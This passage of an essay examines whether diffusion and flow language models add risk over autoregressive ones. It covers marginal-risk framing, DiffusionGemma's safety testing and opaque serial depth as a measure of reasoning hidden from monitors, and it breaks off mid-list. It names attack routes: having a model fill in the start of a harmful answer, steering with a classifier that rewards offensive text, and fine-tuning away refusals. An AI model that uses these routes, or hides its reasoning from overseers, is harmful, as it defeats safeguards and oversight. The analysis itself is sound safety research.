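# Do non-autoregressive language models change the societal risks of autoregressive ones?

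## How the two kinds of model generate text, and what would count as a change in risk

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from a very large body of writing and uses the patterns it finds to write new text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most language models in use are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time, from left to right, and never change a token once they have written it. Since 2025, several companies and laboratories have released non-autoregressive models, whose main selling point is speed. These produce many tokens in parallel or in a flexible order, usually by refining a rough draft over several passes.

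Some developers of non-autoregressive language models say or imply that the change of method adds no significant new risk. To test that claim, we need to know what the new method changes and to define "new risk" so that evidence could show the claim to be false.

### Left to right

An autoregressive model breaks the probability of a whole text into a chain of predictions, one per token. For a text x of n tokens, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Map Language Models*, give the standard formula:

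p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". If each word is one token, the model generates "San Diego is sunny" in four rounds. It first computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws "San". It then computes new probabilities given "San", which make "Diego" likely and "York" very unlikely, and draws "Diego". Two more rounds add "is" and "sunny". The formula is exact because any probability distribution over texts can take this form. However, the rounds have to run one after another, and a bad early choice stays in the text.

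### From noise to text

Diffusion language models use a method adapted from image generation. Training corrupts text to a random degree, and the network learns to recover the original. To generate, the model starts from fully corrupted text and gradually turns it into readable text. Each pass over the current draft is called a denoising step. The main varieties differ in the kind of corruption they use.

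Masked diffusion corrupts text by replacing tokens with a blank symbol. Nie and colleagues used it to train LLaDA, the model they introduced in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025). For each training text, they pick a noise level t at random between 0 and 1 and blank each token with probability t. The network predicts all the blanks together, and only those predictions count towards the training loss. Older fill-in-the-blank models trained with a fixed share of blanks. Varying the share from 0 to 1 prepares LLaDA for every stage of generation, from all blanks to finished text.

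Generation then runs from "□ □ □ □" to the full sentence. *LLaDA-V* (2025), which extends LLaDA to images, gives the basic rule for a step from noise level t to a lower level s. Each blank stays blank with probability s/t and otherwise takes a predicted token, while tokens already in place do not change. The probability is s/t because, in training, a share t of the tokens is blank at level t and a share s at level s. A step from t = 1 to t = 0.5 therefore fills about two of the four blanks, giving perhaps "□ Diego is □", and a step to t = 0 fills the rest. LLaDA's usual sampler is less random. *Watermarking Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes it as predicting every position at each step and then blanking the least confident predictions again. The words are therefore filled in roughly in order of confidence, so "is" may well come before "San".

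Diffusion with random-token noise has no blank symbol. The corruption swaps a token for another one drawn from the vocabulary. DiffusionGemma, an open-weight model from Google DeepMind (anyone can download its parameters), works this way, and the DiffusionGemma Team (2026), in the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, gives the formula. For each position, with original token x₀ and a vocabulary of V tokens, the probability of finding token v at time t is

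P(xₜ = v | x₀) = κₜ · δ(v, x₀) + (1 − κₜ) / V

Here δ equals 1 when v is the original token and 0 otherwise. The procedure keeps each token with probability κ and otherwise draws one uniformly from the whole vocabulary. κ falls from 1 for clean text to 0 for pure noise. At κ = 0.5, about two of the four words in "San Diego is sunny" stay the same, and the result might be "San lamp is seven". Nothing in that string marks "lamp" and "seven" as replacements, so the network has to work out which words are wrong as well as what should replace them. Generation might start from "under lamp seven blue", pass through "York Diego is warm" and end at "San Diego is sunny".

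The model can revise its earlier choices because every token remains open to replacement, which the basic masked procedure does not allow. DiffusionGemma's sampler draws a candidate token for each position and ranks the positions by entropy, a measure of how widely the model has spread its probability over alternatives. It accepts candidates from the lowest entropy upwards until it has used up a fixed budget, then fills the other positions with new random tokens. The sampler repeats this until average entropy is very low and two successive predictions agree, or until it reaches 48 steps. It takes about 12 steps on average.

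In an example from the technical report, the DiffusionGemma Team asked both models for the value of 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², with the answer first and the reasoning after. The autoregressive model, Gemma 4, wrote −1, worked through the calculation, reached −25 and had to append a correction. DiffusionGemma's draft also began with −1, but the model changed this to −15 and settled on −25 after five steps, while it developed the reasoning later in the same draft. The developers chose this example to show a strength, and it doesn't measure how often such revisions succeed. It does show that later tokens can influence earlier ones, and that the finished text can contain no sign of a discarded answer.

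Flow-based models over continuous vectors go further and give up the requirement that every intermediate state be a string of tokens. In the version that Lee and colleagues built, each token becomes a list of numbers as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in that token's own place and 0 everywhere else. "San Diego is sunny" becomes four such lists. Training blends them with random numbers from a bell curve:

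Iₜ = (1 − t) · noise + t · text

Time runs the other way here, from noise at t = 0 to text at t = 1. At each point x along the path, the network estimates the clean text, D, and the model moves in the direction (D − x) / (1 − t), the remaining distance divided by the remaining time. After the model draws the initial noise, the path is deterministic. At the end, the largest number in each list determines the word. Halfway along, there is still so much noise that many of the tens of thousands of entries will exceed the one for "San" by chance, so choosing the largest would give an arbitrary word.

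The label "flow" also covers other designs. Some researchers define flows over discrete tokens, and the DiffusionGemma Team draws on the theory of discrete flow matching. Others keep continuous vectors but use learned ones, which may place related words close together. In *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026), Sander Dieleman, a researcher at Google DeepMind, writes that the choice of vectors is among the things the field has not settled.

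### Why tokens in the same step can clash

Masked and random-token diffusion share a weakness that autoregressive models do not have. When a step updates several positions, the network computes the probabilities for all of them from the previous draft, and the sampler then draws each new token separately, so it cannot take the other new tokens into account.

Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a toy dataset that contains only "new york" and "san diego". Suppose both are equally common and a model has to fill the blanks in "□ □ is sunny". It correctly gives "San" and "New" a 50% chance each in the first position, and does the same for "Diego" and "York" in the second. If it fills both blanks at once, each of the four combinations comes up a quarter of the time, so half the results are "San York" or "New Diego". If it fills one blank first and uses that word to predict the other, the error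 disappears.

The probabilities in the example are already right, so a better network would not fix this. Fixing it would require predicting whole combinations of tokens, and there are far too many of them. DiffusionGemma has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, which allows about 5 × 10²¹ different four-token texts. For the 256 tokens it refines together, the number of possible texts has nearly 1,400 digits. Developers therefore accept the approximation and reduce the resulting errors by taking more, smaller steps or by committing only the tokens that the model predicts with near certainty. DiffusionGemma also passes a summary of its predictions from each step to the next, as a set of self-conditioning vectors. Flow-based models over continuous vectors avoid the problem in principle, because the path moves all positions jointly. Dieleman therefore expects them to do well at generating text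 in very few steps, although he adds that the limited capacity of real networks still makes a single step hard.

The two kinds of model therefore differ partly in degree. A diffusion model that commits one token per step generates text one token at a time, as an autoregressive model does, but in a flexible order. The DiffusionGemma Team describes an intermediate version of its model, which used 192 steps for 256 tokens, as roughly autoregressive in an arbitrary order. A finding about a diffusion model at 12 steps may not hold for the same model at 192.

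### Block by block, and the making of DiffusionGemma

Refining a fixed number of positions is awkward for open-ended answers, because their length isn't known in advance. Several groups independently solved this by using diffusion within a block of text and proceeding autoregressively from block to block. DiffusionGemma calls its block a canvas, which holds 256 tokens. The model encodes the prompt, fills a canvas with random tokens, denoises it, appends the result to the prompt and starts a new canvas. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes four canvases. While the model is denoising a canvas, each position can draw on positions to its left and right, and any token can still change. Once the model moves on to the next canvas, it can no longer change the previous one, just as an autoregressive model can't change tokens it has already written.

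Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma from Gemma 4 26B A4B, an autoregressive model with 25.2 billion parameters, of which it uses about 3.8 billion for any one token. The team started with the released version, which had already been trained for dialogue and reasoning, and trained it further in two stages. In the first, the model learned to denoise blocks of 256 tokens with attention running in both directions. The second combined reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, with training to reach those answers in fewer steps. Together, the two stages used under 10% as many tokens as the original model's training.

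The conversion left the network architecture intact, so a user can load the new parameters into the original design and generate text from left to right with only a modest loss of quality. That makes the two models a natural pair for comparison. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemma 4 26B A4B as the baseline for assessing how readable the diffusion model's reasoning is.

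Other model families of 2025 and 2026 do not have such a close counterpart. LLaDA grew from a research model with 8 billion parameters to 100 billion by version 2.1. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion, at 14 billion, offers autoregressive and diffusion modes in one model. Both have open weights. Gemini Diffusion, also from Google DeepMind, and Mercury, from Inception, have closed weights, so outsiders can use them only through an interface the developer controls. New versions of Mercury have followed in quick succession. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* described that version as, to the company's knowledge, the largest diffusion language model ever trained. Constantin (2026), in *Inception's Mercury 3*, reported that its successor was released on 19 October 2026 and is more than 40 times the size of the first Mercury. Flow-based models over continuous vectors are still at the research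 stage. According to Dieleman, work on continuous methods almost stopped after 2023 and revived strongly in 2026. Cuturi (2026), in *On the Design Space of Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, reports results at 1.7 billion parameters, where one design beat discrete diffusion on four of six likelihood-based tests. Evidence about risk comes overwhelmingly from discrete models, and it would be rash to apply it to continuous ones without further tests.

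### What "new risk" means

Any capable language model carries some risk, so pointing to a harm that a diffusion model could cause does not settle whether the method made a difference. The useful quantity is marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed the idea for models with downloadable weights, and asked how much risk such models add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. For non-autoregressive models the corresponding baseline is a comparable autoregressive model:

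marginal risk = expected harm with the new kind of model − expected harm with the comparable autoregressive one

The change in risk can be negative. It also depends heavily on the baseline, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the baseline is safe. A diffusion model that gives dangerous answers to a third of harmful requests adds no risk of this kind if the autoregressive model it is compared with does the same.

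Their framework has six parts. An analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, establishes how large the risk already is, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence of added risk, estimates how easily new defences could counter it, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied this framework to seven published studies of open models and found six incomplete. A developer's claim that a new method adds no risk has to meet the same standard as a critic's warning that it does.

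Three risks are worth testing because the method of generation could plausibly affect them. One is misuse, the deliberate use of a model to do harm. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers measure failures by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. An autoregressive model can begin a refusal in its first few words, and everything after depends on them. A diffusion model does not have to generate the opening words first. It can also take a text with gaps and fill them in using the words on both sides, which gives an attacker other places to influence the answer.

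The next is monitoring. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers check this reasoning for signs of error or bad conduct, often using another model. Monitorability is how well an overseer can infer facts about a model's behaviour from what it writes. Engels and colleagues point out that a diffusion model may revise a token during denoising, and that later tokens may shape earlier ones, without leaving any record in the finished text. The intermediate drafts might make up for this if overseers can read them.

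The last is provenance, or where a text came from. A provider can watermark text as the model generates it by adding a statistical pattern that a detector with the right key can find. Other detectors look for patterns typical of machine-written prose, and their main failing is false positives, in which they flag human text as machine-written. Both watermarks and detectors may rely on the left-to-right order in which autoregressive models generate text.

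"New risk" can mean three things, and a claim that is true under one meaning may be false under another. The most literal meaning is a new kind of harm, one that autoregressive models could not cause. Kapoor and colleagues give an example from image generation, where people fine-tuned open models to produce sexual images of particular individuals. The way diffusion language models write creates no obvious equivalent, because both kinds of model output text and an autoregressive model can write anything a diffusion model can. A new way of extracting bomb-making instructions would be a new attack that leads to an existing kind of harm.

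"New risk" can also mean a change in the size of a known harm. The total harm depends on how often a model complies with harmful requests, how many such requests people make, and how much damage each answer does. A generation method that makes text faster or cheaper to produce might change the number of requests without changing how often the model complies. It might also reduce the damage each answer does if the model is less capable. Kapoor and colleagues also describe a case with no increase, in which a model repeats biological facts available on Wikipedia and so duplicates a risk that society already bears.

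Finally, a safeguard may stop working, which is easy to overlook because the model itself may be no more dangerous than its predecessor. If a platform relies on a watermark detector built for autoregressive text, and the detector fails on text from a popular new model, the platform is less protected even though nobody has found a new harm. Some safeguards will be unaffected, such as the email filters in Kapoor and colleagues' example, which catch phishing messages whether a person or a machine wrote them. Others can be rebuilt, in which case the added risk lasts only until someone rebuilds them.

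Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their marginal risk framework works only for harms that somebody has already thought of. It can show that a known safeguard still holds for non-autoregressive models, but not that these models create no new kinds of harm.

### The problem of unequal comparisons

Measuring marginal risk requires two models that differ only in how they generate text, and researchers rarely have such a pair. They usually compare a diffusion model with a well-known autoregressive model of about the same size. For instance, *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that LLaDA 8B matched the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-3 8B on 15 standard tasks. But Vicentino (2026) observes in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* that the two models were trained on different texts and with different amounts of computation.

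The inequality between models can be worse in safety comparisons, because models mostly learn to refuse in a separate round of training. If a research group releases a diffusion model with little or no such training, and it answers 60 of 100 harmful requests while a polished commercial chatbot answers 10, the gap may have nothing to do with diffusion. Comparing unequal models can also hide a real effect. A weaker model may look safer than a stronger one because its harmful answers are too garbled to use, even if its method of generating text makes it easier to attack.

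Vicentino tried to remove these differences by training two small models from scratch on the same 50 million tokens of children's stories, for 20,000 steps each, with the same batch size and type of hardware. The models differed sharply in how varied their stories' openings were. Of 1,000 stories from the autoregressive model, 99.8% began with "Once", and only 3.3% had a five-word opening that no other story shared. For the masked diffusion model, 93.4% of stories had a unique five-word opening. Vicentino attributes the contrast to the architecture.

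Even this experiment leaves room for doubt, because the diffusion model had 31.6% more parameters and the paper reports only one training run of each model. The sampling settings also differed. The autoregressive model used a temperature of 0.8, which favours likely words, while the diffusion model started at 1.2, which favours variety, and had a repetition penalty. Some of the diversity may come from these settings. Dieleman identifies this as a common weakness of papers in the field, because diffusion models make it easy to trade quality for diversity during sampling, and a comparison that does not control for this can mislead.

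It is also unclear what a fair comparison should hold equal. In Vicentino's runs, the autoregressive model had begun to overfit by step 14,000, while the diffusion model was still improving at step 20,000, so equal training left them at different stages of learning. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that diffusion did substantially worse when each model saw its training text only once, but gained far more from repeated passes over the same limited text and could overtake the autoregressive model. Matching on computation and matching on data can therefore favour different methods. For questions about society, matching on capability and safety training may be the most informative, since people usually choose among models that can do the job.

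DiffusionGemma partly solves this problem, because it allows researchers to compare three arrangements where most studies have two. Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma's autoregressive mode write in the same way but differ in training, while DiffusionGemma's autoregressive and diffusion modes share the same parameters but write differently. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Gemma 4 scored 82.3, and DiffusionGemma scored 79.8 in autoregressive mode and 73.2 in diffusion mode. The extra training therefore accounts for 2.5 points of the loss and the switch of mode for 6.6. Researchers could use the same comparisons to separate the effects of training and mode on refusals or monitorability.

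The split would be imperfect. The second training stage rewarded the model for capabilities such as helpfulness, mathematics, coding and following instructions, and such rewards may also make a model readier to comply with harmful requests, whatever order it writes in. That stage also tuned the parameters for diffusion in few steps, which puts the autoregressive mode at a disadvantage, and roughly halved the length of the model's output. Shorter output leaves less reasoning for an overseer to read and less text for a detector to measure, so length alone could produce a gap that looks like an effect of diffusion.

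## What developers say about the risks, and what they base it on

Researchers who propose a new kind of language model often include a short impact statement on what the work might mean for society. Companies that release a model usually publish a model card, which describes its training, testing and intended use. In these documents, developers at Meta, KAIST, Carnegie Mellon and Google describe risks that all language models share, but none that are specific to non-autoregressive generation.

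### Two denials

The plainest denial of significant new risks is in *Discrete Flow Matching* (Gat, Remez and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Meta and the Weizmann Institute. The paper presents a general theory of flows over discrete tokens. It says the work "does not introduce significant societal risks beyond those that already exist" with earlier language models, but gives no evidence for this claim.

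Lee and colleagues, whose flow-based model works on continuous vectors, concede slightly more in their impact statement. They acknowledge that making language models more accessible and efficient has the same broad implications as large language models in general, "such as potential for misuse". They say they believe there are "no specific ethical issues that newly emerge in our approach" that need further clarification, but they too give no evidence.

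The two denials differ in scope. "Newly emerge" suggests the most literal sense of "new risk", a kind of harm that autoregressive models could not cause, and the statement is plausible in that sense. The wording of Gat and colleagues is broader and could also rule out a large increase in a known harm, although "significant" leaves room for a small one. Lee and colleagues come close to this second sense when they mention accessibility and efficiency, but they don't estimate the effect on misuse. Neither group discusses the third sense, whether existing safeguards would keep working.

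### The case for "same data, same risks"

There is a reasonable argument for such statements, and its main premise appears in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, where Nie and colleagues introduced LLaDA. They argue that language models get their essential abilities from learning the distribution of real text, and that writing from left to right is only one way to learn it. On this view, any well-trained model of the right general type can follow instructions or learn from examples in a prompt. They appeal to Fisher consistency, the property that a model recovers the true distribution of its training data if it has unlimited data, a large enough network and perfect training. Two models that reach this limit on the same data will behave identically, whatever order they write in.

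The consequence for misuse is easy to state. Suppose a user sends a request q, and H is the set of all answers that would count as harmful. A model's chance of giving a harmful answer is the sum of the probabilities it assigns to the texts in H:

P(H | q) = Σ p(x | q), over all x in H

If an autoregressive model A and a diffusion model B assign the same probability to every finished text, these sums are equal, and both models have the same expected attack success rate on any list of requests. If their distributions are merely close, the difference has an upper limit:

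|P_A(H | q) − P_B(H | q)| ≤ ½ Σ |p_A(x | q) − p_B(x | q)|, over all x

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

Some evidence supports the premise. At 1 billion parameters, Nie and colleagues gave LLaDA and an autoregressive model the same architecture, data and other settings. At larger sizes, they kept the data the same but let the parameter counts differ slightly. Across six tasks, the two kinds of model improved at similar overall rates with more computation. LLaDA did better on some tasks, such as school mathematics, and worse on others, such as questions about everyday physical situations. When Nie and colleagues compared the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA with outside models, they guessed that differences in training data explained both its strengths and its weaknesses. These results all concern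 capability, and they don't show whether the two kinds of model are alike in what they refuse to do.

The argument was also easier to make when the models were small. Gat and colleagues' largest model had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on the same mix of data as Meta's existing Llama 2 and Code Llama. It solved 6.7% of the short programming problems in HumanEval at the first attempt and 13.4% within ten attempts, so a criminal who wanted working code had better options. The language models of Lee and colleagues have 179 million parameters and continue passages of text rather than answer requests, so they have no requests to refuse. One sample from the version that generates text in a single step includes the ungrammatical phrase "an independent team of top scientists could be sent on the more year".

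### Where the case stops

The argument is exact only in a limit that real models do not reach, and being close to that limit may not be enough. Harmful answers are rare in a well-trained model, so two models can be similar overall even if one gives harmful answers several times as often as the other. Suppose model A gives a harmful answer to a certain request 1% of the time, and the total variation distance between A and B is 0.02. Model B's rate could then be anywhere from 0 to 3%, though users would hardly notice a difference between the two in ordinary conversation.

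The method also seems to change what a model learns from its data. LLaDA beat OpenAI's GPT-4o at completing poems in reverse, which is hard for autoregressive models because they learn text in one direction. Nie and colleagues present this as an advantage, and for most purposes it is. It could also affect privacy, if a model that has read a name followed by a description is better at recovering the name from the description. This is conjecture, but it is one way that models trained on similar data could pose different risks.

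Two models that give every finished text the same probability can still differ in what they let a user do. Gat and colleagues show their model filling gaps in computer code, with fixed text before and after each gap. An autoregressive model with the same probabilities contains, in principle, the same information about what belongs in the gap, but it can't use that information directly unless its developer has trained it to fill gaps. It would have to generate whole texts and keep those that matched the fixed ending. If the ending turned up once in a million texts, this would take a million attempts on average, while a model that fills gaps directly needs one. An attacker who wants to fix the end of an answer and let the model supply the rest may therefore find a diffusion model much more convenient.

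Steering is another difference in access, and it could raise or lower risk. Lee and colleagues guide their flow model during generation with a classifier, a second model that scores text for some property. At each step, the flow model estimates the finished text, the classifier scores it, and the sampler shifts the current vectors towards a higher score. They tested four properties, including safety, which they measured with a classifier for offensive tweets. With 1,024 steps, their model's output averaged a safety score of 0.930 out of 1, compared with 0.871 and 0.835 for two discrete diffusion models. With two steps, the scores were 0.869, 0.837 and 0.834, respectively.

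A developer could use this technique to make a model's output safer. The same procedure should work with a classifier that rewards offensive text, if the user has access to the model's internal calculations. The experiment did not include an autoregressive model for comparison, so it cannot show whether steering is easier with the new approach. The researchers could still have discussed steering in their impact statement, as a concrete example of something the new approach might change.

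The "same data" argument also doesn't cover monitoring and watermarks, which can depend on how a model produced a text. If autoregressive and non-autoregressive models produced identical texts, that would settle questions about the content, but not whether monitoring and watermarks work on both.

The small size of the early models is less reassuring now that Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) have scaled LLaDA to 100 billion parameters in *LLaDA2.0*. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* reports that DiffusionGemma, whose training objective draws on the work of Gat and colleagues, solves 94.5% of HumanEval. The two impact statements concern an approach that both groups of researchers hoped others would develop further, and Lee and colleagues call for larger models and datasets. We therefore can't infer much about later models from the weakness of the prototypes.

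Part of the argument still holds despite this growth in capability, because autoregressive models have improved too. Gemma 4 26B A4B, the autoregressive model from which Google made DiffusionGemma, solves 98.8% of HumanEval, and anyone can download it. If malicious users can already get a more capable model from the same company, DiffusionGemma may add little to the harm they can do. This is the strongest argument that its marginal risk is low, but it depends on the two models refusing harmful requests about equally often and on the diffusion model's greater speed making no important difference.

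### What Google tested in DiffusionGemma

Google provides more evidence than the two research groups do. In DiffusionGemma's model card, it reports that the model underwent the same safety evaluations as its proprietary Gemini models. These combined automated tests with human assessment and covered five kinds of content:

- child sexual abuse and exploitation
- dangerous content, such as encouragement of suicide or instructions for causing real-world harm
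- sexually explicit material
- hate speech
- harassment

Google ran the tests without safety filters, which are separate programs that block harmful requests or answers. This was sensible for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can run it without filters. Testing this way also shows how the model itself behaves. Outsiders who test a closed model through its developer's interface often cannot distinguish the model's behavior from the effects of its filters, and may lack even basic facts about the model. The DiffusionGemma Team had to list the size of Mercury 2, Inception's closed diffusion model, as unknown and estimate its speed from response times.

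Google says that DiffusionGemma produced "minimal policy violations", did much better than Gemma 3 and Gemma 3n, two earlier generations of its open models, and rarely refused harmless requests. These results concern the second sense of "new risk", the size of a known harm, and are the only direct evidence about harmful answers in any of these developers' documents.

The comparison with Gemma 3 cannot isolate the effect of diffusion, however, because DiffusionGemma started from Gemma 4 and began with whatever safety training that model had received. The card gives no violation rates for any model, but suppose Gemma 3 broke Google's policies on 10% of test requests, Gemma 4 on 1% and DiffusionGemma on 3%. Google could truthfully report a large improvement over Gemma 3, even though the conversion to diffusion had tripled the rate. It could report the same if the conversion had halved the rate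 to 0.5%. Google writes that DiffusionGemma, "like Gemma 4 models", outperforms the older generation, but does not compare DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4.

Google's model card gives scores for both models on 15 capability benchmarks, and DiffusionGemma scores lower than Gemma 4 on 14 of them. For safety, the card gives no scores or number of test requests, and it doesn't define "minimal". Readers can't tell whether the two models differ in safety, or whether the tests were large enough to detect a difference. If Gemma 4 broke the safety policies on 1% of requests, a test with 100 requests would produce about one violation, and one or two more from DiffusionGemma could easily be chance.

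It is also hard to tell how much of Google's summary is specific to DiffusionGemma. Google reports few violations "across all model sizes", but DiffusionGemma comes in only one size, so the wording may have come from a card for a whole family of models. This doesn't mean that Google skipped the tests.

Using the same tests as for Gemini makes the results comparable, at least for Google's staff, who can see the numbers. But tests designed for autoregressive models may contain only ordinary requests. They would then miss attacks that exploit the new method, such as supplying the end of a harmful answer and asking the model to fill in the beginning. The card does not describe the test requests, so it is unclear whether Google tried such attacks.

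The card's list of risks is similarly general, and most of it would fit any model that handles text and images. It covers harmful content, malicious use, privacy violations and the reinforcement of bias. The proposed remedies include usage guidelines, education for developers and users, and filtering personal information from the training data. Google opens the safety section by calling provenance and security "paramount" for open models, where "provenance" probably means the origin of the model itself. The card contains nothing about watermarks or detecting DiffusionGemma's text.

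### What the technical report adds

The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* has no safety section. It compares Gemma 4 with both modes of DiffusionGemma, with and without written reasoning, on 20 benchmarks that all measure capability. The five known limitations it lists also concern performance, such as lower scores than Gemma 4, occasional repetition of words and slower service when many people use the model at once.

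The report does address one safeguard, transparency. DiffusionGemma passes self-conditioning vectors between denoising steps. These are lists of numbers that people can't read directly, so they might hide part of the model's reasoning. The team writes briefly that the vectors correspond closely to readable tokens, "preserving the model's algorithmic transparency", and cites two studies, including the one by Engels and colleagues. This is the only place in these documents where developers address the third sense of "new risk" and give evidence. The remark doesn't cover refusals or watermarks.

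DiffusionGemma inherited Gemma 4's parameters, so it may also have kept Gemma 4's refusals. The report gives some support for this, since the team adapted the reinforcement learning data from Gemma 4's, which may have included examples of when to refuse. But the conversion disrupted other inherited behaviour. Early on, the model struggled to reason coherently and often repeated itself, and it needed extended training to recover.

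On tasks with images, the released version of DiffusionGemma still sometimes omits the marker that separates its reasoning from its answer. Reasoning normally helps, but because of this fault the model scored 54.3 on a test of image understanding with reasoning and 66.0 without it. The team found the problem too late to fix it. The conversion may have preserved refusals better than this formatting, but only a direct comparison could establish that.

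Users can also change the model after release. The team published a toolkit for further training and demonstrated it on Sudoku. DiffusionGemma solved none of the test puzzles before this training and 84.4% after the team trained about 8 million added parameters, equivalent to roughly 0.03% of the model's total. Someone could try to weaken the model's refusals by training it the same way on examples of harmful answers. Users could do the same to Gemma 4, so this adds to marginal risk only if DiffusionGemma is easier or cheaper to alter. The report describes further training as a cheap way to adapt the model, but does not compare the cost with that of adapting Gemma 4.

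In the model card, Google encourages developers to add safeguards suited to their own products. But on its developer page, Google recommends DiffusionGemma mainly for local use, and says a compressed version fits in the memory of a consumer graphics card. People who run the model on their own computers decide whether to use any safeguards, so its built-in refusals matter more than they would in a hosted service. Google has the safety tests and both models, so it could publish violation rates for Gemma 4 and for both modes of DiffusionGemma.

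## What can be calculated from the generation method alone

Some of the safety consequences of how a model generates text can be calculated without running the model. Three calculations bear on monitoring, provenance and misuse: how much hidden computation a model can do, whether a watermark designed for autoregressive text still works, and how long a filter must wait before it can check an answer. These calculations show what a design makes possible but not whether a model will do it, so the results are predictions for experiments to test.

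### The longest hidden chain

Gemma 4, DiffusionGemma and most other current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. During one pass through the stack, information only moves up the layers. An autoregressive model can carry a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom only by writing a token, which it reads at the start of the next pass. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than fit in one pass, the model has to put some of the work through the text it writes, where an overseer can see it.

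Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) expressed this argument as a number in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation a model can run without passing through a state that people can read. To measure it, they break the model's computation into simple operations on one or two numbers each, such as addition or multiplication, and count the operations along the longest path between two readable states. Operations that run in parallel don't lengthen the path. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because two pairs can be added at once and their sums combined afterwards. Adding n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

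The worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

- The first hidden layer needs a multiplication and a ReLU, which makes 2.
- The second needs a multiplication, a sum of four numbers (2 rounds) and a ReLU, which makes 4.
- The output needs a multiplication and a sum of four numbers, which makes 3.

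The total depth is 9. Suppose a program runs the network ten times, feeding each output back in as the next input. The depth is then 90 if people can't read the numbers passed between runs. If they can, it is still 9, because the chain breaks at each readable number.

The formal definition takes the shortest route to the same result:

depth(f) = minimum over circuits C that compute f of (length of the longest path in C)

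Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit the size of the circuits because a huge lookup table could otherwise replace almost any computation with a short one. Nobody knows how to find the minimum depth for a large network, so researchers measure the longest path through one circuit, usually the model's own code, to get an upper bound. For the Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator gave bounds about 28% higher than careful calculation by hand.

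### Why denoising steps multiply the depth

Engels and colleagues applied the calculator to Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma with a context of 256,000 tokens. The last row of the table scales their worst case down in proportion to the number of steps.

| Model and assumption | Upper bound on depth | Relative to Gemma 4 26B A4B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, states between steps readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
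| DiffusionGemma, states unreadable, 48 steps | 608,016 | 28.6 |
| DiffusionGemma, states unreadable, 12 to 16 steps | about 152,000 to 203,000 | about 7 to 10 |

The large difference comes from what DiffusionGemma passes from one denoising step to the next. Each step runs the whole network on the current draft and the self-conditioning vectors from the previous step, so the steps must run in order. If people can read everything passed between steps, the longest hidden chain of computation covers only one step. Otherwise it runs through all of them, as in the tiny network that takes its own output as input.

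The worst case assumes that the sampler runs for its maximum of 48 steps. It usually stops after 12 to 16, so Engels and colleagues put the usual depth at about a third of the published figure. The hidden chain also ends with each canvas, because only the finished text carries over to the next one. An answer of four canvases at 12 steps each takes 48 steps in total, but its longest hidden chain is only 12 steps.

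Ordinary growth in model size has a much smaller effect. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for one pass through a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d the length of the vector that represents each token, and S the number of tokens in the context. Both logarithms are rounded up. A model with 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a context of 262,144 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 18 + 17) = 5,220. Doubling the context adds 60, or about 1%. Running the network twice without a readable state in between doubles the total.

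Further training to make DiffusionGemma faster reduced its number of steps, which also shortened its longest hidden chain. An intermediate version used up to 192 steps, so its worst case would have been about four times as deep as the released model's. The same reasoning applies to the flow-based model of Lee and colleagues, even though its intermediate states are not strings of tokens. Its hidden chain is about 1,024 passes long when it uses 1,024 steps, and the version that generates text in a single step has no more hidden depth than one pass.

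The figure of 28.6 is a ratio of two upper bounds, and it may be too low. Gemma 4 26B A4B has a bound of 21,235, higher than the 13,750 for the larger Gemma 4 31B. The 26B model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network, and the calculator counts a long sorting operation that groups the tokens by expert. The model uses the sort only for efficiency and later reverses it, so Engels and colleagues say it adds no real depth and leave it out of their general formulas. Those formulas put DiffusionGemma's depth with unreadable states at roughly Gemma 4's multiplied by the number of steps, or about 48 times Gemma 4's in the worst case.

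### What counts as readable

The right figure, 1.1 or 28.6, depends on whether people can read the states between steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide this. One is to check whether an overseer can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the state alone. The other is to look at what the state was trained to do, since a state trained to imitate human text probably means what it appears to mean. They note that if tokens count as readable, a diffusion model that passes only tokens between steps has the depth of a single pass.

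Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, developed the approach based on training into a stricter rule. A state counts as readable only if all of the following hold:

- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, such as text or code.
- The state contains only tokens that got their meaning from that training.
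- Nobody has since altered the model so that it treats the tokens as a different kind of data.

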